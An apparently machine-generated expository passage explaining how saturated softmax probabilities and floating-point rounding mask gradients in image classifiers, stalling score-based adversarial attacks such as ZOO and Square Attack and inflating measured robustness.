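# Gradient masking by saturated output probabilities: how score-based attacks are reduced to label-only attacks

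## What does an attacker see, and what is gradient masking?

Gradient masking is a property of a machine-learning model that makes attacks fail by hiding the direction in which an attacker should search, even though inputs that fool the model still exist. It matters mainly to people who test models, because a model that hides this direction can look just as robust in test results as one that is actually hard to fool. One cause is saturation, in which the model reports probabilities so close to zero or one that a small change to the input barely changes the reported values, or doesn't change them at all. An attacker who reads those probabilities learns little more than the model's final answer.

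The models concerned are classifiers. A classifier takes an input, for instance a photograph, and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network does this by computing a raw score for every class, the logit, and then turning the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities. The usual conversion is the softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

With two classes, the softmax reduces to the sigmoid, 1 / (1 + exp(−m)), where m is the difference between the two logits. The predicted label is the class with the largest logit. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit, so a negative margin means the classifier got the input wrong. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number changes the probabilities but not the predicted labels, so two classifiers can make identical decisions with very different confidence.

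An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the classifier gets it wrong. The limit is called the perturbation budget and written ε. For images, researchers often measure the change with the ℓ∞ norm, which means that no pixel value can change by more than ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a typical budget is 8/255, or about 0.031, and two images that close look the same to a person. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right under attack.

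### Gradients, scores and labels

Attackers differ in what they can see. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates white-box attackers, who have full knowledge of the system, from black-box attackers, who may have only query access, meaning they can submit inputs and read the returned predictions, as any customer of a cloud service can. Full knowledge lets an attacker compute gradients through the model. Black-box attackers have to rely on the model's output. Score-based attacks use the returned probabilities or logits, while decision-based (label-only) attacks use only the predicted label.

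Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs using three pixels, and its margin for "cat" is 20x₁ − 10x₂ + 5x₃ plus a constant. For one picture of a cat, the margin is 0.9, and the sigmoid of 0.9 is 0.71. The table shows what the classifier returns for that picture and for a copy whose first pixel is brighter by 0.01.

| What the attacker receives | Original picture | First pixel brighter by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
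| Gradient of the loss | (−5.8, 2.9, −1.4) | (−5.0, 2.5, −1.2) |
| Scores for cat and dog | (0.71, 0.29) | (0.75, 0.25) |
| Label | "cat" | "cat" |

The gradient gives, for each pixel, how fast the attacker's objective rises as that pixel gets brighter. The attacker therefore needs only one reply to work out that the first and third pixels should be darkened and the second brightened. Changing each pixel by 0.026, which is within the budget of 8/255, reduces the margin by 0.91 and changes the label to "dog".

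The score-based attacker has to use queries to learn the same thing. Brightening the first pixel raised the probability of "cat" from 0.71 to 0.75, so the attacker should darken that pixel, and two more queries show which way to change the other two. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, so the number of queries rises quickly with image size. After two queries, the label-only attacker knows only that both pictures lie on the same side of the boundary. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) remarked in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* that labels encode less about a model than probabilities do, and that realistic attackers more often get only labels.

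### Climbing the loss

The gradients in the table are gradients of the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives to the correct class y. The loss is 0.34 for the cat picture. It is close to zero when the model is confidently right and grows without limit as p_y falls towards zero. An attacker tries to increase the same loss that training reduces.

The standard way to push it up is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as a benchmark attack. It starts at the original input or at a random point within the budget, and repeats one update:

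x_new = Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓ loss) )

Every pixel moves by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection Π brings any pixel that has moved further than ε from its original value back within that limit. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. PGD became the most popular test of a defence, so much of the evidence on robustness came to depend on the gradient of the cross-entropy loss being a reliable guide for the attack.

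With saturated outputs it doesn't. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the gradient out as

∇ₓ loss = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓ z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇ₓ z_i

Each term of the gradient has a factor, either 1 − p_y or some p_i, that shrinks towards zero as p_y approaches one. The ℓ∞ version of PGD uses only the signs of the gradient's components, so a small gradient doesn't stop it. But computers have finite precision, and when p_y is close enough to one, the computed gradient is exactly zero. Its sign is then also zero, and the attack leaves the image unchanged. Croce and Hein point out that anyone can cause this by multiplying an ordinary classifier's logits by a large constant, which changes none of its decisions.

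### The term and its varieties

Papernot and colleagues used the term "gradient masking" for defences that build a model without useful gradients. Their example was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an attacker no useful gradient because it copies the label of the closest training example. They also showed that such defences protect little, because an attacker can query the target for labels, train a smooth substitute on them, find adversarial examples on the substitute, and use those against the target. This attack worked even against defensive distillation, a training method that shrinks the gradients around the training points. A survey from the same year, *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016), also applied the term to defences that try to conceal gradient information.

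The term later took on a broader meaning. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) applies it to any defence that breaks attack algorithms by making the gradient too small, too noisy or wrong in direction. (CLEVER is a score meant to give a lower bound on the change needed to fool a model, and masking inflates it.) Masking can also be unintentional. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) examined image classifiers whose training data included adversarial examples from a crude one-step attack. Training had made the loss curve sharply around each data point, so the local gradient was a poor guide to the loss farther away. In one of these classifiers, the average gradient was longer than in an ordinary model, 0.17 against 0.10. In the cat-and-dog example, by contrast, saturation shrinks the gradient towards zero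 as the model becomes more confident, but the gradient still points in the right direction.

The best-known taxonomy comes from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They use "obfuscated gradients" for the cases in which the design of a defence makes masking unavoidable, and distinguish three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, because the defence contains an operation that has no derivative or because it is numerically unstable.
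- Stochastic gradients vary from one run to the next, because the defence randomises the input or the network.
- Exploding and vanishing gradients come from defences that feed the output of one network evaluation into the next many times over, which amounts to an extremely deep network.

To find out how common obfuscated gradients were, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to have white-box robustness, without a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks that stayed within each defence's stated budget broke six of these completely, leaving five with accuracy of 5% or less and one with 9%, and partly broke the seventh, leaving it with 55%. The other two defences used forms of adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples. Their accuracies of 47% and 15% held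 up under attack, though they were lower than those claimed for some of the broken defences.

Saturation fits the taxonomy a little awkwardly. It makes the gradient vanish, but the taxonomy attributes vanishing gradients to very deep computation, and a softmax can saturate without depth. Its cause is numerical instability, which places it with shattered gradients. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) treat it similarly in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, where their example of masking is a saturated softmax whose numerical instability leaves both loss and gradient at zero. Saturation also counts as obfuscation if it is designed into a defence, for example by multiplying the logits by a thousand. If a network simply became overconfident in ordinary training, its gradients are still masked, but not by design.

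### Why a failed attack proves little

Robust accuracy measures the worst case, so an input counts as safe only if no change within the budget fools the classifier. Nobody can try every change, so evaluators run an attack and count the inputs that survive it. Every adversarial example the attack finds is real, but an input is also counted as safe when the attack fails to find an adversarial example that exists. The resulting figure is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy and may be far above it.

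Sometimes the measured robust accuracy is clearly too high. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers that read voting ballots, includes runs with a budget of 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the image with any other image. The true robust accuracy must therefore be 0%, but one iterative gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss left a ResNet-20 network, a small standard image classifier, at 16%. The paper attributes this to gradient masking.

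At ordinary budgets, evaluators have no such impossible result to warn them of masking. The defence that Zhang and colleagues examined combines predictions from noisy copies of an image at several resolutions. Under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, its robust accuracy was about 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs. An adaptive attack, meaning one built for this defence, reduced those figures to 11% and 14%. The masking came from randomness and from the way the defence combines its votes, not from saturation, but an evaluator who had stopped at the first result would likewise have overestimated the defence's robustness. Designers can make this mistake even when they try adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the defences they selected, although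 the designers of almost all of them had already tried adaptive attacks of their own.

An attack that doesn't use the gradient can check whether the gradient is misleading. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) recommends this check and calls it the most important reason to run gradient-free attacks. A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows and more, so gradient attacks should succeed more often. If a gradient-free attack succeeds more often instead, something is probably masking the gradient.

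If a score-based attack beats a gradient-based one, it is safe to infer gradient masking. People also infer that there is no masking when the score-based attack does worse, which is not safe. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with SPSA, a score-based attack that estimates the gradient from small random nudges. SPSA was weaker on most of the paper's models, and the paper takes this as confirmation that they do not mask their gradients. That may well be right, but SPSA would also do no better than PGD if something hid the gradient from both attacks.

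Saturation can mask gradients. Multiplying the logits of the cat-and-dog classifier by 100 makes the margin of the original picture 90, so the probability of "cat" falls short of one by less than 10⁻³⁹. The picture with the brighter first pixel now has a margin of 110. A score-based attacker sees (1.00, 0.00) for both pictures, to as many decimal places as any service is likely to print. The adversarial example remains at the same distance of 0.026 per pixel.

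Carlini and colleagues, who recommend the check, warn that thresholding a model's outputs will stop attacks that need confidence values. They advise also trying at least one label-only attack, which is slower but which a defence is less likely to disable by accident. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, note that many robust training methods create a plateau around each data point, which masks both the gradient and numerical estimates of it. Both groups give a mechanism but no measurement of how much a score-based attack degrades as a softmax saturates.

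## How do output probabilities end up at almost exactly zero or one?

With two classes the softmax is a sigmoid of the margin, so at a margin of m the correct class gets the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

and the other class gets the remainder, e^(−m) / (1 + e^(−m)). For margins above 3 or so the remainder is close to e^(−m). Each extra unit of margin then divides it by about 2.7, and every 2.3 units put another zero after its decimal point.

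An attacker who reads scores depends on how far p moves when the margin moves. The derivative is

dp/dm = p(1 − p)

The derivative of p with respect to the margin m is largest, at 0.25, on the decision boundary, and shrinks like e^(−m) for large margins. Lowering the margin by 0.1 lowers p by about 0.0007 if the margin was 5, and by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ if it was 20.

The size of the margins depends partly on the scale of the logits, which does not affect the decisions. Multiplying every logit by a positive constant c, the inverse of the temperature, turns a margin of m into cm, and 1 / (1 + e^(−cm)) tends to 1 as c grows, however small the positive margin m is. For the cat picture from the earlier example, c = 10 raises the probability from 0.71 to 0.9999. *Improved Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (Gupta and Ajanthan, 2022) points out that changing c alone can take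 a softmax with any number of classes from the uniform distribution (c = 0) to a one-hot vector, which has a single one and zeros elsewhere (c → ∞).

### Many classes and separate outputs

With K classes, the probability of the top class is

p₁ = 1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠1} e^(−(z₁ − z_j)))

*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) reduces the multi-class case to the two-class formula by defining the margin as the top logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other logits. For K classes, this margin is smaller than the gap between the top two logits by at most ln(K − 1), which is 2.2 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand. Thresholds worked out for two classes therefore hold for more classes to within that amount.

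The derivatives also approach zero. The probability p_i of class i changes at the rate p_i(1 − p_i) as its own logit rises, and at the rate −p_i p_j as the logit of another class j rises. When one probability is near one and the rest are near zero, each of these products has at least one factor near zero.

Some networks replace the softmax with a separate sigmoid for each class, because a photograph may contain both a cat and a dog. The documentation of the machine-learning library PyTorch has an example with 64 such outputs. Each sigmoid depends only on its own class's logit, so several outputs can be close to 1 at the same time. In 32-bit arithmetic, logits of 18 and 25 both give exactly 1, and the ranking between the two classes is lost. A softmax over the same two logits would return 0.9991 and 0.0009. A softmax can never round two classes to 1, since at most one probability can exceed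 a half, but it can round many classes to 0 and lose the ranking among them.

When a classifier has a single sigmoid output, rounding affects its two classes differently. If it reports only the probability of "cat", a cat picture with a margin of 20 gets exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, while a dog picture with the same margin gets 2.06 × 10⁻⁹. The margin can therefore be recovered only for the dog picture.

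### What the computer stores

In exact arithmetic the probabilities never reach zero or one. But computers keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the numbers they can represent are much more densely packed near 0 than near 1. Barron and colleagues note that in the 32-bit format, 1 plus anything below roughly 10⁻⁷ is still 1, whereas values near zero can be as small as about 10⁻³⁸. The softmax denominator is 1 + e^(−m), so once e^(−m) is too small to change the sum, p comes out as exactly 1. The smaller probability has e^(−m) in its numerator, where nothing is added to it, so it stays above zero until m is much larger.

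The table gives the top probability and the other one as an attacker would receive them.

| Margin | Four decimals | 32-bit | 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9933, 0.0067 | 0.993307, 6.69 × 10⁻³ | 0.993307, 6.69 × 10⁻³ |
| 10 | 1.0000, 0.0000 | 0.999955, 4.54 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.999955, 4.54 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 20 | 1.0000, 0.0000 | 1, 2.06 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 − 2.06 × 10⁻⁹, 2.06 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 40 | 1.0000, 0.0000 | 1, 4.25 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1, 4.25 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
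| 110 | 1.0000, 0.0000 | 1, 0 | 1, 1.69 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |

With four decimals, the top probability rounds to 1.0000 once the other probabilities sum to less than 0.00005, which happens at a margin of ln 19,999, or about 9.9. Each further decimal raises that margin by only 2.3. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2019) tabulates the limits that determine the thresholds for number formats, including bfloat16 and half precision, two 16-bit formats that developers use to save memory and time.

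| Format | Top probability becomes 1 at a margin of | Other probability becomes 0 at a margin of |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 5.5 | 87 to 93 |
| half precision | 7.6 | 10 to 17 |
| 32-bit | 16.6 | 87 to 104 |
| 64-bit | 36.7 | 708 to 745 |

The right-hand column contains ranges because some hardware and software replace subnormal numbers, the very smallest ones, with zero, and some keep them. The middle column is for the standard formula; a perfectly rounded 32-bit result would stay below 1 until a margin of 17.3. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) and *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) use a slightly lower 32-bit threshold of 23 ln 2, or about 16. They assume that adding a number to 1 has no effect if the number is smaller than the gap between 1 and the next representable number, but with rounding to the nearest number,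 it must be smaller than half that gap. This difference doesn't affect the argument.

Standard code subtracts the largest logit from every logit before it takes exponentials. This prevents overflow, which in 32-bit arithmetic would otherwise start at logits of about 88, but it doesn't keep small exponentials from becoming zero. In *When Attention Goes Blind*, Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues (2026) observed such zeros in three pretrained language models. They occurred in the softmax inside the network that computes how much weight each word gives to earlier ones, and the more distant words got a weight of exactly zero. Blanchard and colleagues call underflow after the subtraction harmless because a term that small can't affect a sum that contains a 1, but somebody who wants to read the small probability itself gets zero instead.

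### Near-binary outputs and rounded outputs

The two probabilities share a denominator, which cancels when one divides them. What remains is e^(z₁ − z₂), and therefore

log p₁ − log p₂ = m

Near-binary outputs at full precision still contain the margin. In the 32-bit column above, the row for a margin of 20 shows a top probability of exactly 1, yet ln 1 − ln(2.06 × 10⁻⁹) is 20.0. Rounding the top probability loses almost no information about the margin, because the small probability still encodes it. Blanchard and colleagues' error bound for the exponentials implies that the recovered margin is off by only a few millionths, even at a margin of 40. With more classes, taking logarithms recovers every logit up to a shared constant, as the PyTorch forum post *Logits vs. log-softmax* explains.

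No transformation can fully recover the margin from outputs that have been rounded to a few decimals or have underflowed to zero. A reply of (1.0000, 0.0000) is compatible with every margin above 9.9, so an attacker cannot distinguish a margin of 10 from one of 110. Rounding loses precision even before the smaller probability prints as zero. A value of 0.0003 puts the margin between 7.96 and 8.29, and 0.0001 puts it between 8.8 and 9.9. An interface that prints four significant digits instead of four decimals would return 2.061 × 10⁻⁹ for a margin of 20, which fixes the margin to within 0.0003.

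When the cat-and-dog classifier's logits are multiplied by 100, its probability of "dog" in 64-bit arithmetic is 8.2 × 10⁻⁴⁰ for the original picture (margin 90) and 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸ for the copy with the brighter first pixel (margin 110). An attacker can recover both margins by taking logarithms, and so learns that brightening the pixel moved the picture further from "dog". In 32-bit arithmetic the second probability becomes zero. The first does too on hardware that drops subnormal numbers, and only then is the attacker left with just the label. The classifier can fairly be called saturated at either precision, so whether saturation reduces a score-based attack to a label-only attack depends on how many digits of the small probabilities reach the attacker.

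### The correct class drops out of the gradient first

Rounding affects gradients at lower margins than it affects scores. Written out in logits, the cross-entropy loss is

−log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_j e^(z_j)

The derivative of the second term with respect to a logit z_i is the softmax probability p_i. The derivative of the first term is −1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The gradient with respect to the logits is therefore the vector of probabilities minus the one-hot label, which is p_y − 1 for the correct class and p_i for every other class. These components sum to zero. Multiplying each component by the gradient of its logit with respect to the pixels, and adding the results, gives the formula that Croce and Hein use.

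The gradient component for the correct class vanishes first because standard code computes p_y, which rounds to 1 once the margin reaches 16.6, and then subtracts 1. The other components are the small probabilities, which remain positive until they underflow at a margin of about 87 or more. Barron and colleagues give the example of logits (9, −9, −9), where the first class is correct. The loss should be 3 × 10⁻⁸, but standard JAX functions return exactly zero for both the loss and its gradient with respect to the first logit. Prieto and colleagues named this error Softmax Collapse. Blanchard and colleagues had considered the same rounding in 2019 and judged it safe to add the small sum to 1 when computing probabilities. This is safe for p_y itself, where the relative error is tiny, but it produces a 100% error in p_y − 1, which is used in the gradient.

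So between margins of about 17 and 87, the computed gradient can be nonzero but point in the wrong direction. Suppose that brightening the three pixels changes the "cat" logit at rates of 30, −4 and 2, and the "dog" logit at rates of 10, 6 and −3. The differences are 20, −10 and 5, as in the original example. If all the logits are multiplied by 20, the cat picture has a margin of 18. An attacker following the exact gradient would still darken the first and third pixels and brighten the second. But rounding removes the "cat" term from the computed gradient, so an attacker following that gradient would brighten the first pixel as well, which raises the margin. Saturation alone would only shrink the gradient, but rounding changes its direction. The exact zero that Croce and Hein describe occurs at higher margins, when the other probabilities underflow too, or earlier if the other logits don't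 depend on the pixels.

*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) bounds the relative error by dividing the largest possible rounding error by the size of the true gradient. The number format fixes the largest rounding error, at 2⁻²³ for 32-bit numbers, while the size of the true gradient contains the factor 1 − p, so the bound grows roughly like e^m. Using a fixed rounding error suits the subtraction of two numbers close to one, but it is too pessimistic for small probabilities, which keep their relative precision almost down to underflow.

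### Where such margins come from

Designers can deliberately saturate a network's output probabilities by changing the temperature between training and use. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) describes training the network at a high temperature T and then setting T back to 1 "so as to increase the confidence of its predictions". Training divides the logits by T, so the network learns logits about T times larger than usual, which are no longer scaled down in use. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) measured this effect at T = 100. The absolute values of a network's ten logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 without distillation, and in most cases the smaller probabilities rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Designers can also saturate a network by adding a penalty during training, as in a design mentioned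 by Brendel and colleagues that pushes the network's sigmoid units to their extremes.

Ordinary training also pushes output probabilities toward zero or one, even when nobody intends it. The two-class loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), falls as the margin m rises. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can lower its loss just by scaling up its logits. Prieto and colleagues found that after this point the updates aligned strongly with the direction that scales up the logits without changing any prediction. They trained small networks on tasks such as addition modulo 113, with no penalty on large weights.

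Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, limits the margin's growth but doesn't necessarily keep it below the threshold. Barron and colleagues studied AdamW, a common training algorithm that divides each gradient by its recent typical size plus a small constant. A shrinking gradient therefore still produces full-sized steps until it is about as small as the constant. The gradient shrinks like e^(−m) as the margin m grows, so with the default constant of 10⁻⁸ the margin should level off near ln 10⁸, or 18.4, just above the 32-bit threshold of 16.6. In their experiments on modular addition, the margin settled at 17.9 with a loss function free of the rounding error. With the standard loss, margins repeatedly reached the threshold and fell back. Barron and colleagues add that margins this extreme are uncommon in standard large-scale training.

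Rounding can inflate logits further. Once it removes the correct class's component from the gradient, the remaining components no longer add up to zero. Liu and colleagues proved that, under idealised assumptions about a late stage of training, this imbalance makes the average weight of the last layer and the average feature feeding into it reinforce each other and grow exponentially. Computing only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic removed the resulting jumps in training loss. Large logits alone don't prove that outputs are saturated, however, because this growth is largely common to all classes and so cancels in the softmax. For some examples, the margin even falls back below the threshold.

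Output probabilities saturate sooner on easier tasks. When Prieto and colleagues gave the network fewer examples to memorise, Softmax Collapse set in earlier. When they replaced the long, sparse codes for the input numbers with random 14-digit binary codes, which made memorising harder, the network generalised without weight decay. A classifier that only has to tell filled ballot bubbles from empty ones plausibly saturates for the same reason.

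Networks whose weights can only be −1 or +1, a restriction meant to save memory and computation, can also produce saturated probabilities. Gupta and Ajanthan attribute the vanishing gradients of these networks partly to softmax outputs that are already one-hot.

Careless code adds further errors, typically by computing a probability and then taking its logarithm. PyTorch's documentation for *torch.nn.functional.log_softmax* warns that doing these two steps separately is numerically unstable. In an experiment on handwritten digits, *DeepStability* (2022) used an unstable softmax that returned exactly 0.0 for one class. The next step divided zero by zero, and the invalid result spread through the network's weights. PyTorch's loss for sigmoid probabilities avoids infinities by clamping every logarithm at −100. But in 32-bit arithmetic, when an output whose target is 0 rounds to 1, the loss jumps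 from about 16 to 100 and stays there however much the logit rises. The stable formulas in *TwinTURBO* (2025) use logits throughout, which removes the underflow for improbable classes. They still add the small exponentials to 1, so a confident correct prediction gets a loss of zero. Fixing that requires another change to the loss function.

At lower numerical precision, probabilities saturate at smaller margins. In bfloat16, the top probability rounds to 1 at a margin of 5.5, which corresponds to a probability of 99.6% and is not unusual for an image classifier. Prieto and colleagues saw collapse begin earlier with 16-bit than with 32-bit arithmetic, and earlier with 32-bit than with 64-bit. An interface that prints two decimals shows the top probability as 1.00 from a margin of only 5.3. The underlying probabilities need not be saturated in that case, and the operator may have rounded them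 only to keep the output tidy.

Extreme margins seem to be rare among classifiers trained to resist attacks. Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, compared the logits of 19 such models on CIFAR-10 and found only one with logits large enough to cause precision problems. That model and one other had an average confidence of 0.948. The average for the rest was 0.666, leaving out two models whose logits were unusually close to zero. Even an average confidence of 0.948 corresponds to a two-class margin of only 2.9, far below every threshold in the tables, so the rounding must happen on the individual images where the model is most confident.

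## Why do score-based attacks stall on saturated outputs?

A score-based attacker submits two slightly different images and compares the classifier's output scores to see which image is closer to fooling it. If the scores agree to the last digit, the attacker can't tell. Some attacks use these comparisons to estimate the gradient, while others make random changes and keep the ones that help. When the scores are identical, the estimated gradient is zero, and no random change registers as an improvement.

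### Estimating the gradient

The attacker first chooses an objective f(x), a number calculated from the scores that falls as the image x gets closer to a wrong label. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, proposed an early attack of this kind, whose name stands for zeroth order optimization, meaning optimisation from function values alone. It nudges one pixel value up and down by a small amount h and computes

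ĝ_i = [f(x + h·e_i) − f(x − h·e_i)] / 2h

where e_i is one for pixel value i and zero for all the others. They set h to 0.0001 throughout. Each pixel value costs two queries, so one full gradient for a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels would take 536,406. ZOO therefore estimates 128 randomly chosen components at a time, updates those pixel values and moves on. For large images it starts with a coarse pattern of, say, 32 by 32 pixels, which it enlarges to full size, and refines the pattern later.

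Other attacks nudge all the pixels at once. They draw m random directions u₁, …, u_m and average

ĝ = (1/m) Σ_j [ (f(x + μu_j) − f(x)) / μ ] u_j

Directions in which f rises quickly get a large weight, so the average points roughly along the gradient. NES (*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, 2018) and SPSA both use this type of estimator. The bandit attack of *Prior Convictions* (2018) saves queries by assuming that the gradient changes little between consecutive steps and between neighbouring pixels. Once they have an estimate, most of these attacks proceed like PGD.

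Every term in both formulas contains a difference between two values of f. If all the probes return the same scores, every difference is zero, so ĝ is zero and an update that follows ĝ or its sign leaves the image unchanged. Averaging over more probes doesn't help if their differences are also zero. ZOO's Newton variant, which also estimates the curvature, stalls too because it falls back on the gradient estimate when the curvature isn't positive.

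With two classes and exact arithmetic, saturation shrinks the gradient estimate without changing its direction, so even a tiny difference between outputs would be enough to guide the attack. Chen and colleagues argue that a rough estimate suffices, since some successful attacks need only the sign of each component. Their argument covers small errors, but a component estimated as exactly zero has no positive or negative sign for the attack to follow.

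The smaller the probe, the sooner the zeros appear. For the cat-and-dog classifier with its original logits, ZOO's two probes of the first pixel differ in margin by 0.004. If the service prints four decimals, the two printed scores are certain to differ only at margins below about 3.6, even though printed scores start to vary at 9.9. An attacker can choose a larger h to make the difference easier to see, but the estimation error grows with the square of h.

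### Searching without a gradient

Random search dispenses with the estimate. SimBA, one such attack, works through a set of mutually perpendicular directions and tests up to two small steps along each. The best-known method comes from Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, and its ℓ∞ version runs as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which shifts every colour channel by +ε or −ε at random.
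2. Pick a square at a random position and set the shift inside it to +ε or −ε, again at random for each channel.
3. Query the classifier and compute the loss, which is the score of the correct class minus the largest other score.
4. Keep the new image if its loss is strictly lower than the best so far, and otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat from step 2 with squares that gradually shrink, until the label changes or the query budget runs out.

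When every candidate ties, step 4 discards them all, so each query tests the opening stripes with only one square altered. These tests become less useful as the squares shrink. In a run of 10,000 queries on a 32-by-32 image, where the first squares cover 30% of the picture, the side of the square falls from 18 pixels to 1, and each of the last 2,000 queries differs from the opening stripes by at most one pixel.

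Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, state the acceptance rule for random search with "lower or equal" instead of "lower". This makes hardly any difference on ordinary scores. On a plateau, the attack then accepts every candidate and moves at random, which tests more varied patterns but doesn't guide it towards the boundary.

Random changes to an input have little effect on the margin in high dimensions. Suppose the margin is linear in 3,072 pixel values, with slopes of equal size s but mixed signs. An attacker who knows the signs can lower the margin by 3,072·ε·s by changing every pixel by ε. If the attacker instead picks the direction of each change at random, the effects mostly cancel. The margin then typically moves by √3,072·ε·s, or about 55·ε·s, and is as likely to rise as to fall.

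Real networks are more easily fooled by random patterns than this calculation suggests. Andriushchenko and colleagues found convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, particularly sensitive to stripes. They attacked three classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a budget of 0.05. On one of these, VGG-16-BN, the attack failed on 0.0% of the images and the median number of queries was 1, so the opening stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images. A copy of that network with saturated outputs would assign the same labels, so the same stripes would fool it on those images too, even though the plateau would stop the search from improving on a failed guess.

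### Is random search immune to gradient masking?

The Square Attack paper claims that the attack "is not affected by gradient masking" because it doesn't rely on local gradients. Good evidence supports this for some kinds of masking. One test used a handwritten-digit classifier from Mądry and colleagues, whose gradient masking is known to defeat PGD in the ℓ2 norm (straight-line distance). At a perturbation budget of 2.5, PGD with 100 random restarts left robust accuracy at 36.0%, while a single run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%. The gradient was misleading on this classifier, but the scores must still have fallen when a square-shaped change to the image helped the attack.

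The argument fails if the scores don't change. Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove a convergence result for a variant of their method, but it guarantees only that the search reaches a point where the gradient of the loss is close to zero. On a perfectly flat loss the gradient is zero everywhere, so the starting image already meets this condition.

*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2020) states that "a form of gradient masking" can neutralise score-based attacks. The paper gives this as one reason for concentrating on other black-box attacks in its study of nine defences, so it assumes the effect rather than measuring it. Both papers can be right, because masking stops random search when it flattens the reported scores but not when it leaves them informative.

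### One probe at a margin of 40

If a picture has a margin of 40 between two classes and a probe lowers it to 39.5, the probability of the wrong class rises from 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ to 7.0 × 10⁻¹⁸, a change of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. The probability of the correct class falls by the same amount, but even 64-bit arithmetic stores it as exactly 1 before and after the probe. The log-odds, log p_y − log p_k for the correct class y and the wrong class k, fall by exactly 0.5.

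Whether the attacker can detect a probe's effect therefore depends on the objective as well as on the digits. The table shows the result for each objective. The last column uses a higher margin, at which the smaller probability is zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

| Objective | 64-bit, margin 40 → 39.5 | Four decimals, margin 40 → 39.5 | 32-bit, margin 110 → 109.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct class's probability, p_y | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
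| Probability difference, p_y − p_k | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Wrong class's probability, p_k | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ → 7.0 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Log-probability difference, log p_y − log p_k | 40 → 39.5 | ∞ → ∞ | ∞ → ∞ |
| Logit margin, z_y − z_k | 40 → 39.5 | 40 → 39.5 | 110 → 109.5 |

An attacker can compute the logit margin only if the service returns logits, and even logits rounded to one decimal place would show the drop of 0.5. The rounding in the middle column applies only to the probabilities.

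Suppose the model reports probabilities to four decimals and the attacker knew 80 successive steps that each lower the margin by 0.5, from 40 to zero at the decision boundary. The printed scores would stay at 1.0000 and 0.0000 for the first 60 steps and change only in the last 20. If all the logits were ten times larger, the same steps would lower the margin by 5 each, from 400 to zero, and the printed scores would change only in the last two.

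A real attacker doesn't know the steps in advance, so the readable range at the end is of little use. Square Attack accepts a candidate only if it strictly improves the score, so it rejects the first helpful step, which leaves the score unchanged, and the second step starts from the same place. From a margin of 40, a single candidate would have to lower the margin by more than 30 to reach the readable range.

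With two classes, rounding can make different scores equal but can't swap their order. If the printed loss falls, the true margin has fallen too. The strict rule, which accepts a step only if the printed loss falls, therefore never accepts a step in the wrong direction, but it can reject good steps whose improvement is lost to rounding.

### Why ZOO takes logarithms

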